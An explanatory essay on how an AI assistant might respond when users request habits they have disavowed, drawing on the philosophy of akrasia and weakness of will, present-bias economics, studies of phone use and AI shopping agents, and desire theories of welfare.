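# How an AI assistant should respond to habits a user disavows but keeps choosing

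## What it means to keep choosing a habit one disavows

AI assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that respond to requests in ordinary language, such as finding a video, helping with a game or an essay, or ordering dinner. Users sometimes ask for things they have said they want less of. Developers then have to decide whether the assistant should treat such a request like any other or weigh what the user said earlier against it. This is partly a design question, but it also involves the very old question of how a person can think one thing best and do something else.

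Three invented users show what this looks like. Ines tells her assistant on Sunday that she wants to be off her phone by midnight, but at 12:40 on Tuesday night she asks it for more videos like the last one. Daniel says he hates procrastinating, but asks for help with a game when he has an essay due. Ruth says she wants to stop ordering fried chicken on weeknights, then tells her shopping agent (an assistant that can buy things) on a Wednesday to order the usual.

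Each of them enjoys a habit they have disavowed, meaning they have sincerely said that they do not want to have it or to act on it. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar person, who likes scrolling through social media over a bag of snacks but knows that it does them no good in the long term.

### Acting against one's own judgment

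Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against what one judges, at the time, to be best. It is not obvious that anyone ever does this. In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates disputes the common opinion that people often know what is best and fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. He first gets his listeners to agree that people call a pleasure bad only because of what follows it, such as disease or poverty, and that they call those things bad because they hurt. Good and bad are then the same as pleasure and pain. On the common explanation, therefore, a man does what he knows is bad because the good overcame him, which Socrates finds ridiculous. It can only mean that the man accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, and nobody who has measured the two correctly does that. He measured badly because near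 pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do. Plato has Socrates conclude that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

If that is right about Ines, then at 12:40 the next video looks large because it is seconds away, Wednesday's tiredness looks small because it is hours away, and she does not at that moment think it better to stop. She needs to measure the two more accurately, and a delay would help only if she used it to measure again. The argument depends heavily, though, on reducing good to pleasure. Socrates himself invites his opponents to withdraw that step if they can name some other good, and many people think they can.

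In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle replies that the Socratic view plainly contradicts the observed facts, but he keeps part of it. He likens what the akratic person knows to the words of actors, sleepers, drunks and madmen. Kraut (2022), in *Supplement to Aristotle's Ethics*, takes this to mean that an ordinary person's grasp of what to do is loose enough to lose its clarity and its power to motivate. Kraut also points to Aristotle's remark that the ignorance ends once the episode is over. So Ines could say "I should be asleep" at 12:40 and only half mean it, then mean it fully at breakfast.

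Most of the modern debate starts from Donald Davidson's statement of 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. On Davidson's definition a person acts akratically in doing *b* if and only if:

- they do *b* intentionally;
- they believe that some other action *a* is open to them;
- they judge that, all things considered, *a* would be better than *b*.

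The definition does not require a loss of control. In J. L. Austin's example, a dessert is cut into one segment per diner, and he takes two, calmly and even with finesse.

R. M. Hare denied that there are such cases. He held that sincerely agreeing that one ought to do something now means doing it, if one can. Someone who says "I ought to stop" and carries on is therefore either unable to stop or only reporting what other people would say they ought to do. Ruth, for example, may mean only that her doctor would disapprove. Both things happen, but it is hard to believe that they cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a good counterexample from Michael Bratman. Sam is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

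Sam is a problem for Davidson too. Davidson accepted that people do what they most want and most want what they judge better, and he made room for akrasia by separating "all the reasons I can see favour *a*" from "*a* is better". His akratic person is like a detective who grants that all the evidence points to the colonel but has not yet concluded that the colonel did it. Sam seems to have drawn his conclusion and is drinking anyway, so his case fits Davidson's definition of akrasia better than it fits Davidson's explanation.

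A harder objection is that the person may change their mind at the crucial moment and change it back afterwards. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, answers with the example of a divorce lawyer who tells a client's secrets at a party and immediately regrets it. The lawyer had excellent grounds for keeping quiet, had kept quiet many times before, and returned to the old judgment within minutes without learning anything new. Two changes of mind without reasons would be no less irrational than akrasia, and would be a more complicated explanation. This seems right about the lawyer, but it is less convincing when the original judgment was less firm. Saying "I hate procrastinating" once doesn't show a settled view that this essay matters more than this game.

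### Breaking a resolution

Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is different from akrasia. He focuses on resolutions, which are intentions people form partly to defeat contrary desires they expect to have later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in the face of the very desires it was meant to defeat. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, but drinks after one, is not weak-willed, because revising that resolution is sensible.

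Holton's example of akrasia without weakness of will is a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but cheerfully says he has never intended to. Weakness of will without akrasia also happens, because a strong desire can change a person's view of what is best, and they then break their resolution with a clear conscience.

Ines's two messages fit several of these descriptions, and the assistant would see the same words in each case. If she made a real decision on Sunday, knowing what she is like at midnight, and at 12:40 keeps watching while still thinking she ought to put the phone down, she is both akratic and weak-willed. If by 12:40 she wants another video so much that she has come to think one late night does no harm, she is acting on her judgment and so is not akratic, but she is weak-willed because she has given in to the temptation her resolution was meant to resist. If she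 decided nothing on Sunday and only said what she would like, the way people say they would like to read more, she is akratic if she keeps watching while thinking that sleep would be better, but she has no resolution to break. If she has learned since Sunday that her Wednesday shift is off, and stays up for that reason, neither term applies.

Alison McIntyre, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, thinks a person who fails but stays clear-headed about their reasons has at least resisted rationalising. On this view, the Ines who knows she is doing wrong is typically in a better state than the Ines who has changed her view. If McIntyre is right, an assistant that asked Ines to justify herself at 12:40 might mostly get her to produce excuses.

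Tenenbaum thinks Holton has not captured what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", and that the irrational cases are all akrasia. *Notes to Weakness of Will* (Stroud and Svirsky 2025) records that Holton became less sure of his reading. Experiments by Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, suggest that the everyday notion is a loose cluster, affected by several factors. This dispute matters little for the assistant. The word "lapse" can cover both a single choice of the habit that the person judges wrong at the time and one that the person has resolved against.

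### Preferences, vices and what is good for a person

Economists draw a related distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what an observer infers they want from their choices. Ruth says she wants to place fewer weeknight orders, but her order history suggests she wants fried chicken. Hare would treat the order history as decisive, because he holds that choices show what a person really judges best. Anyone who believes in akrasia has to treat that history as evidence that can mislead.

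Current assistants tend to favor what people prefer in the moment, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to how developers train them. Developers show raters pairs of candidate answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This training rarely accounts for what a user thinks of the exchange a week later.

These habits are harmless vices, meaning that the harm they do is small, falls mainly on the person and can be undone. They can still be hard to drop. Holton describes a smoker who would rather give up for good than not, but who also reasons, correctly, that no single cigarette will do much harm and that this one will be a great pleasure. He prefers to smoke each cigarette as it comes, so he never gives up. Ruth can reason the same way about each Wednesday. Daniel fits the definition less well, because he cannot always put right a missed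 deadline. None of the three is yet acting under compulsion, in which a person's judgment and ordinary incentives have largely lost the power to stop the behaviour.

Whether a lapse is bad for the person depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort answers to that question into three groups.

According to pleasure-based theories, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. Ines's enjoyment at 12:40 and her headache on Wednesday therefore belong on a single scale, much as they do for Socrates. Her disavowal matters only if it affects how she feels, for instance if guilt makes the videos less enjoyable.

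Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Ruth wants the chicken and also wants to be someone who does not order it, so a desire theorist has to say which want counts, or how much each counts.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want them. On this view, Daniel's essay might be worth finishing even if he would really rather play, although play could reasonably be on the list too.

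Anderson and colleagues decline to choose among philosophical theories of well-being. They claim only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide to well-being. This claim is safe, but it does not settle what to do about Ruth's dinner.

### What the assistant could do

When Ruth asks for the usual, her agent could respond in roughly four ways.

- **Comply.** The agent places the order and makes no mention of what she said before.
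- **Comply with a remark.** The order goes through, and the confirmation adds a sentence recalling that she wanted to cut down on weeknights.
- **Add friction.** Friction is a delay, extra step, reminder or limit that makes a choice slower or harder without ruling it out. The order might wait ten minutes, or Ruth might have to confirm it twice.
- **Decline.** The agent does not place the order, and Ruth has to get her chicken some other way.

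Remarks, friction and declining overlap a little. A reminder is friction if Ruth must get past it before the order goes through, and a remark if it arrives with the receipt. Declining to place the order may amount to heavy friction for someone who can still order through the restaurant's own app on the same phone.

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. They say today's assistants act as concierges unless a safety rule applies. They have not tested this design on anyone like Ruth, but their proposal does show that plain compliance is also a design choice.

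Comparing an assistant to a person is of limited use, because an assistant can both recall a user's earlier statement word for word and act on the new instruction. A friend might well remember what Ines said on Sunday and tease her about it, but usually isn't the one who fetches the next video. The shop that sells Ruth her chicken may keep a record of every order, but its staff have usually never heard her say that she wants to stop. An assistant also serves millions of people under one policy, so its misjudgments affect far more people than a friend's do. If a million people send requests like Ines's on one night, and the policy is wrong about one in twenty, fifty thousand of them wait for no good reason.

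### The argument for interfering

The case for adding friction, when a user has not asked for it, needs four premises:

1. The user judges the habit to be worse than what they would otherwise do.
2. That judgment has authority over the choice, so that someone who wants to serve the user should side with the judgment.
3. Friction would help the user to act on it, at a cost worth paying.
4. The assistant may add it.

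Together, these premises give a reason to add friction, though other considerations could outweigh it. If any premise is false, this argument fails.

Whether a user such as Ines, Daniel or Ruth really judges the habit worse is a question of fact, and the several versions of Ines show that two messages do little to settle it. Hare would say that the request is strong evidence that the user doesn't judge it worse.

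The authority of a person's judgment against their own habit is more contentious than it looks. Nomy Arpaly, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, writes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief", and beliefs can be wrong. In inverse akrasia, a person acts against their best judgment and does better than if they had followed it. Sebo reaches a similar conclusion in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*. A person can have one view of what is best for "me" and another of what is best for "the part of me currently in control", and Sebo argues that acting on the narrower view is sometimes rational. If so, an assistant would sometimes be wrong to side with Sunday's Ines.

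Whether friction would help Ines is an empirical question, and a true premise about her judgment is not evidence that it would. She might wait out a ten-minute delay and then watch for an hour, or open another app.

A delay could do Ines good, and a company could still have no business imposing it on her without her permission. Anderson and colleagues want their well-being mode to be opt-in, with its objectives stated, its pushback explained and the user free to override it. Ines hasn't opted into anything like that; she has only said once, on a Sunday, that she wants to be off her phone by midnight.

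## Finding out what the gap between words and choices means

The case for interfering with a habit depends on the user judging it to be worse than the alternative. Ines's remark on Sunday suggests that she does, but people's words and choices can differ for several reasons, some of which don't involve that judgment.

### What can produce the gap

At least six things could be going on, sometimes more than one at once.

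| Explanation | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A lapse | Ines thinks she ought to be asleep and keeps watching. | She says so at the time, or regrets it the next morning although she has learned nothing new. |
| A change of mind | Ines has found out that her Wednesday shift is off. | She can say what changed, and she has no regrets. |
| Inattention | Ines thinks it is still about half past eleven. | The clock surprises her, and she stops. |
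| Lip service to a norm | Ruth says she should eat less fried food because people generally say so. | She says it mostly to people who would approve, and takes no step towards it even when a step would cost her nothing. |
| A wish to cut down but not stop | Ruth is happy with chicken on one weeknight but not on three. | She can name a number, and this order falls within it. |
| Staying only because others do | Daniel plays because his friends are online. | He would give up the game if they did too, but not on his own. |

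Inattention is the easiest of these to check, because the assistant can mention the time and see whether Ines stops. A wish to cut down is nearly as easy to check, because Ruth's agent could ask how many weeknight orders a month she would be content with. If she says four and this is the second, the order doesn't conflict with her wish.

Lip service is harder to tell from a lapse because in both cases the person disavows the habit and then continues it. An assistant can't tell which it is from Ruth's order history. It would help to know whether she has ever made an effort to stop, such as filling the freezer with other dinners, and whether she regrets ordering afterwards. Her regret is weak evidence, though, if she expresses it only when people expect her to.

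The last explanation in the table may be more common than it sounds. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real stakes to measure what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. The standard measure takes everyone else's use as given, and by that measure the apps left students better off. The result turned negative once the researchers also counted the harm an app does to people who stay off it while others use it, such as social exclusion. Large shares of active users would have preferred each app not to exist.

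Someone in that position may not be weak-willed. Daniel may be right to join his friends now that they are already playing, even though he wishes none of them had ever started. If so, a ten-minute delay would make him late without helping him.

Choices alone rarely show which explanation is right. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) calls this problem famously underspecified, meaning that many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour. Ruth's eight Wednesday orders in a row are consistent with her loving fried chicken, but also with her regretting every order.

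### Present bias

Economists often explain lapses by present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that a person reverses an earlier plan when its moment comes. The usual formula, known as beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, gives the value of a course of action as

value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad the action is for the person now, u₁ is how good or bad it is one period later, and so on. Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience and reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. Beta (β) lies between 0 and 1 and applies once to everything after the present. If beta is 1, there is no present bias.

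Suppose Ines values one more hour of videos tonight at 6 and the resulting tiredness tomorrow at −8, and that her beta is 0.6 and her delta 1. In the morning, both the videos and the tiredness lie in the future, so beta shrinks both. The extra hour is worth 0.6 × (6 − 8) = −1.2, and she prefers sleep. At midnight, the videos are immediate, so beta shrinks only the tiredness. The hour is now worth 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2, and she prefers the videos. With these values, her preference reverses whenever her beta is below 0.75, even though the values themselves stay the same all day.

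Ordinary impatience cannot create a gap between Ines's words and her choices. If beta is 1, the extra hour is worth δ(6 − 8δ) in the morning and 6 − 8δ at midnight, which always have the same sign. Even if she were very impatient, with a delta of 0.7, she would plan at breakfast to stay up and then do it.

The formula describes what Ines prefers at 12:40, not what she thinks is best, so it fits whether she chooses the video against her own judgment (akrasia) or has persuaded herself that it is the best choice.

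There is some evidence that people do choose this way. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* describe an experiment with thirsty people. When they chose between juice now and twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now. When they chose between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% took the smaller amount. If people's tastes had changed roughly at random, some would have become more patient and others less, so a consistent shift towards the immediate drink looks more like temptation.

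The juice choices, though, compare near dates with distant ones, and nobody making them has gone back on a plan. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, documented such static reversals between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and also dynamic reversals, in which people rank the same two rewards differently as time passes. Ines's case is dynamic. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* shows how a static reversal becomes a dynamic one. Someone who would take $100 today over $105 tomorrow, but $105 in 11 days over $100 in 10, will want the $100 instead when day 10 comes, if their basic preferences have not changed. The same post expresses some doubt about economists' usual assumption that this reversal is irrational.

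That proviso is a problem because Ines learns things between Sunday and Tuesday night, for instance that she isn't sleepy, or that the series is better than she expected. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) examined what researchers can conclude from studies that ask people to rank some options in advance and again once they know more. They assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning that a person has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it. Under that assumption, the answers show that a person is inconsistent only if the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one. So if Ines plans every morning to stop at midnight, and stops on some nights but not on others, she could have no present bias and be responding sensibly to how each evening turns out. They note that reversals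 stark enough to rule this out are rare.

One of their examples suits Daniel. He plans to divide his essay equally between two evenings, and on the first evening he can revise the plan. In the appendix, Strack and Taubinsky derive

(γ − 1)m = E₀[log(E₁[θ₂]/θ₁)] + log β

where m measures how far he shifts work towards the first evening on average, γ is how steeply the work gets harder as he does more of it, and θ₁ and θ₂ are how burdensome working is on the first and second evenings. E₀ and E₁ stand for what he expects when he makes the plan and when he revises it. A negative m means that he puts work off. The first term on the right reflects how his tastes and circumstances have moved, and the second reflects present bias. An observer who sees only how much work he postponed sees the sum of the two, and either one could account for all of it.

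Strack and Taubinsky find a way to solve this problem when people can put a price on the options. For Ines, this might mean asking her on Sunday, and again on Tuesday night, how much money she would want to give up the extra hour, though no ordinary assistant will run that experiment.

A record of choices is even harder to interpret without an earlier statement to compare it with. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) assesses attempts to test for inconsistency using only the choices people end up making, and finds the problem very challenging. Without Sunday's remark, Ines's viewing history would look like that of someone who enjoys staying up late. The remark may be a poor guide to what she wants, but it is the only sign that her viewing needs explaining.

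### What session length hides

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform that aims only to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

They model the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while system 2 looks ahead. The user watches one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

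- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants more.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one before system 2 can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

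A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which brings system 2 nothing and uses up time worth *W*. Adding the phases together gives

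expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 sees this coming and the user never opens the app.

Take two users for whom *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| | *q* | *p* | Items wanted | Items watched after that | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
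| User B | 17/18 | 0.5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |

A and B both watch 19 items on average. B gets almost exactly what B came for, while A gains from the first ten items and loses nearly all of that gain over the next nine. Average session length is therefore not enough to distinguish them. Knowing the full distribution of session lengths would not solve the general problem either because, as long as the user keeps coming, swapping the values of *p* and *q* changes the benefit without changing the distribution.

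The model also reproduces a pattern that puzzles platforms, in which a user who seems increasingly satisfied suddenly quits. If the platform makes A's content steadily more moreish, A's sessions get longer until *p* passes 10/11, or about 0.91. A's expected benefit then falls below zero, and A quits altogether.

Content that appeals to impulse can also be good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case in which more moreish items are also more valuable to system 2, as a gripping documentary might be. In that case, raising *p* helps the user at first and harms them only past a certain point.

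Other evidence can separate A from B. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing that with the time they do spend. Both users watch 19 items, but A would ask for 10 and B for 18. They also suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths. Their formula implies that A's average benefit is 1 however long the session lasts, while B's is about 3 after 5 items and about 17 after 19. Inserting a break would also help, since nearly half the items A watches come after A has stopped wanting them, and a user who often leaves as soon as a break appears had probably been watching without wanting to. A platform can also look at how often people come back, because long visits from a shrinking number of users suggest high moreishness and low value.

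Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to real users. The model leaves out how habits build up over time, and it treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which many philosophers would dispute. But the point about session length does not depend on the platform's motives. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a well-meaning third party, such as a browser plugin that reorders a feed for the user's own good, would make the same mistakes if it could see only engagement. Ines's assistant is in the same position if it learns what she likes from what she watches, even if its developers mean well.

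### Asking people while they are on their phones

Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, asked people during phone sessions whether they should stop, which session length alone doesn't show. They put an app on the phones of 37 Android users in the United States for at least two weeks. Up to 16 times a day, it displayed "Reflecting on my phone usage, I should [] using my phone now," and the user filled the blank with a number from 1 (stop) to 10 (continue). The app then recorded how much longer the session lasted. This gave 5,772 sessions with both an answer and a recorded time.

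Zheng and Choe split the answers at 5.5 and the remaining time at five minutes, thresholds they admit are arbitrary. They report that people leaned towards stopping in 28.3% of sessions, 51.4% of sessions went on for more than five minutes, and both were true of 14.9%. The shares for the other combinations can be found by subtraction.

| | Went on for more than 5 minutes | Stopped within 5 minutes |
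|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards "stop" | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Leaned towards "continue" | 36.5% | 35.2% |

So about one session in seven looks like Ines's. More surprisingly, people's answers barely predicted how long they would go on. When people leaned towards stopping, they went on for more than five minutes 53% of the time, compared with 51% when they leaned towards continuing. Across the whole scale, the correlation between the answer and the remaining time was only 0.07.

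Zheng and Choe interviewed 19 of the participants about particular sessions and found that "continue" usually meant finishing what they were doing. One participant answered "continue" and stopped 90 seconds later because she had done what she wanted to do. Another stopped to let the dog out. The gap between answers and behaviour therefore does not mean that people routinely ignored their own judgment. Answers at the lower end of the scale, from 1 to 5, tracked behaviour somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30.

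The word "should" in the sentence also matters. Zheng and Choe treat the answers as intentions, but someone can think they should stop without intending to. The question is therefore a fairly good test for akrasia, which requires a judgment held at the time, but a poor one for lip service, because someone who believes only that adults ought to be off their phones by midnight would give the same low number. Some of the 14.9% are presumably lapses, but these figures don't show how many.

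For a finer measure, Zheng and Choe put the remaining time and the answer on a common scale and subtracted one from the other. The resulting gap was larger between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. than in the morning. At night people stayed on for 18 minutes after answering, against 13 in the morning, but most of that difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the person, the app and similar factors. After that adjustment, people were still more inclined at night to say they should stop. People stayed on games, social media and other media apps longer than on messaging apps, but were no more inclined to say they should stop. If this holds more widely, the late hour mainly affects what Ines thinks of her watching, while the videos mainly affect how long she watches.

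The interviews included examples of several explanations from the first table. One participant could hardly believe that she had used her phone for half an hour longer than she intended, which is an example of inattention. Another said it was time for a little break after an hour and a half of work, and saw no problem. The hardest case was a man with insomnia. He had tried leaving his phone in another room, even on another floor, but this mostly made him more anxious about sleeping. He now uses the phone to relax, knowing that it is "not ideal, but it's good enough for now." On many nights his behaviour would not match his answers, but he has thought about it more carefully than most people, and locking his phone would probably make things worse.

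Zheng and Choe also tested whether software could predict the gap as it happened. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, with 35 inputs such as the time of day, the app in use and the length of the previous session. The best version used data from other participants and gave more weight to the user's own earlier days. Its squared error was about a fifth lower than that of always guessing the user's average so far (an R² of 0.208). A model trained only on other participants did worse than a constant guess at predicting whether someone new would say they should stop. Predictions of the time left in a session were off by about ten minutes on average, while the median time left was about five minutes.

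An assistant acting on predictions like these would often be wrong about Ines. It could ask her instead, but several participants said that being asked made them reflect and perhaps changed what they did next.

The 14.9% comes from a selected group and should not be applied to people in general. Zheng and Choe recruited people who used their phones for at least three hours a day and were interested in cutting down, and they excluded five who answered "continue" nearly every time. The sessions with a question were also unusually long, with a median of eight minutes against under two for all sessions. A wider sample might well show a smaller gap. But Ines, Daniel and Ruth all say they want to change, so Zheng and Choe's participants resemble them more than the average phone owner does.

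### Telling an agent and showing it

A shopping agent like Ruth's can learn what she wants from what she tells it or from her past orders. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these two sources using lotteries. Each of 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Each person later made 13 new choices of a similar kind. One agent, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's earlier choices, and another received only the written instructions. Ellis and Huang counted how often each agent picked the lottery that the person went on to pick.

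The agent given a person's earlier choices matched 74% of their later ones, and the agent given their instructions matched 71%. An agent with no information about the person matched 65%, so both sources helped, and the difference between them is small. Two well-chosen earlier choices worked as well as the instructions. People seem to have trouble writing the instructions, since the match rose to 73% when Claude wrote them from the person's 13 choices. People were also poor judges of which source suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that did better, which is not statistically different from chance.

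Ellis and Huang's results don't establish that Ruth's agent should go by her orders and pay less attention to what she says, because the agents are scored on whether they predict what people will choose. A good prediction serves someone only to the extent that their choices are good for them or are what they want on reflection. That is reasonable to assume with lotteries, since nobody had disavowed either option beforehand, but it is the point in question with Ruth. An agent that has seen her order history will predict fried chicken on Wednesday, and by this measure it will be right every time she lapses. Her remark that she wants to stop will count as noise, because it makes the prediction worse. Ellis and Huang recognise this problem, and leave to future work the cases in which present bias or a wish to sound respectable makes people's words differ from their choices.

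Their results also suggest that Ruth's dinner would depend on which language model was choosing it. When the models had both the instructions and the earlier choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang connect this with differences in how the two companies train their models. Nobody chose either percentage as an answer to whether a person's words should outweigh their habits.

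An assistant can also try to infer why people do what they do. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that assistants which attend only to what users do repeat behaviour that works against the users' needs, as when a student who wants to master a subject has a chatbot do her homework. Their software observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, used a language model to combine observations into guesses about motives, and proposed actions based on those guesses. The proposals scored significantly higher for addressing the participants' underlying needs, and equally well for immediate usefulness.

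These results are encouraging, but the group was very small. In a separate test, the guesses about motives scored much higher for depth than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37, on a scale from −3 to 3) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). With someone like Daniel, the added depth might not be worth the lost accuracy. An agent that decides he is playing because he is afraid of failing the essay might start reassuring him, when he is playing only because his friends have come online.

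People also guess how the systems that interpret them work and often change their behaviour accordingly, as *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out. If Ruth notices that mentioning her diet makes dinner arrive later, she may well stop mentioning it, and her agent will then have only her orders as evidence of what she wants.

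## Which of a divided person's desires count towards their welfare

Even if Ines sincerely thinks at 12:40 that she ought to be asleep, sleeping may not be better for her. On a desire theory, that depends on what she wants, and at 12:40 she wants two incompatible things. Philosophers have proposed several rules for which of a person's desires count, and these rules imply different conclusions about whether she would be better off asleep.

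Some invented numbers make it easier to compare the rules and see which facts each depends on. At 12:40, Ines's desire to keep watching has strength 6 and her desire to sleep has strength 4. On Wednesday, her wish that she had slept has strength 8. Nobody can measure desires this precisely, and philosophers disagree about what the strength of a desire is.

### Tonight's desires and tomorrow's

The simplest rule is that the best thing for a person is whatever they want most at the time. By this rule, Ines should keep watching, because six is more than four. An observer can apply it just by seeing what she chooses, without second-guessing her. But it means that nobody could knowingly choose what is worse for them. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto themselves. They did what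 they most wanted, but they would have been better off leaving the lever alone.

A desire theorist can answer that death deprives this person of everything they would have gone on to want and get. That answer relies on later desires, though, so it replaces the simple rule with a sum over time. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out how such a sum works. Each fulfilled desire adds its strength to the person's welfare, and each frustrated desire subtracts its strength. If Wednesday's wish counts in full, then

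watching = 6 − 4 − 8 = −6

sleeping = −6 + 4 + 8 = 6

and Ines is better off asleep.

Heathwood defends this approach with the case of a patient who knows he needs the dentist but is too weak-willed to go. Staying away is good for him in itself, because he wants to avoid the drill, but bad for him overall, because toothache and being unable to eat what he likes will frustrate many of his later desires. If he were going to die straight after the appointment anyway, he would do better to skip it. The next video could likewise be good for Ines in itself but bad for her overall, so a developer can think she would be better off asleep without thinking her enjoyment is worthless.

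What Ines wants on Wednesday may depend on what she does on Tuesday. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines choosing to stay at home with *King Lear* and never regretting it, when he would never have regretted going to a party either. If only the preferences he ends up with counted, each evening would be better than the other. The solution, as Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, explains it, is to judge each evening by the desires the person would have if they spent it that way. Let *r* be how strongly Ines would wish on Wednesday that she had slept, if she watched, and let *s* be how glad she would be to have slept, if she slept. Then

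watching = 6 − 4 − *r*

sleeping = −6 + 4 + *s*

and sleeping is better whenever *r* + *s* is more than 4. If her regret would be 8, sleeping wins even if she would never give a good night's sleep another thought. If *r* and *s* are both 1, watching wins.

Philosophers also dispute whether a desire counts when it concerns another time. R. M. Hare counted only desires about the time at which a person has them, and Heathwood's 2005 theory has a similar requirement. On that approach, a person's wish on Wednesday not to have a headache that day counts, but their regret on Wednesday about Tuesday does not. If the whole 8 is regret, it is excluded and watching comes out ahead by 6 to 4.

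Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, is less sure that regret should be disregarded. He imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday, but coming to hate the idea as the day approaches. The old desire no longer seems to matter. But if he would regret missing the jump for years afterwards, perhaps he should make himself do it. This suggests that desires about the past count but desires about the future do not. If so, what Ines wanted on Sunday for Tuesday night does not itself count towards her welfare, and is only evidence of what she will want on Tuesday and Wednesday.

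Another view discards an old desire only if the person wanted it fulfilled on the condition that they still had it at the time. Most people's wishes about their own funerals don't have that condition, and neither do resolutions. If Ines resolved on Sunday to put the phone down at midnight, she wanted to do so even if she no longer felt like it by then. On this view, a real resolution still counts on Tuesday, but a remark about what would be nice probably doesn't.

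Even the arithmetic is open to question. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* distinguishes being drawn to something from being averse to its absence. On this account, people benefit from getting what attracts them but aren't harmed by missing it, and they are harmed by getting what they are averse to but don't benefit from avoiding it. In the paper's example, someone who hates the idea of being covered in ants gains nothing from an ordinary walk to work without ants. Suppose that Ines is drawn to the videos (6) and to sleep (4), and that on Wednesday she hates having stayed up (8). Watching is then worth 6 − 8 = −2 and sleeping is worth 4, so sleeping still wins, but by 6 instead of 12.

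An unsuccessful reminder does some harm on either way of counting desires. If a reminder makes Ines more averse to staying up and she stays up anyway, she frustrates a stronger desire than she would have without the reminder.

### A life as a whole

Parfit's main objection to summing uses an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You have a lifetime's supply. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, although the desire would become very painful if it went unfulfilled for an hour. You would rather not be an addict, but this preference is much weaker than your desire for the drug each morning. Summing implies that the person who injected you has done you a favour, which Parfit finds implausible.

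A video feed could do something similar to Ines. If each clip makes her want the next with strength 1, and the next one plays at once, thirty clips add 30 to her total and easily outweigh a bad Wednesday. A summing rule would then reward an assistant for making people want whatever it can supply.

Parfit concludes that only global preferences should count, meaning preferences about a whole life or part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer a life without the addiction, and has already taken the morning cravings into account in forming that preference. Parfit also compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. Adding up the days would favor the second life if it were long enough, but most people would prefer the fifty years.

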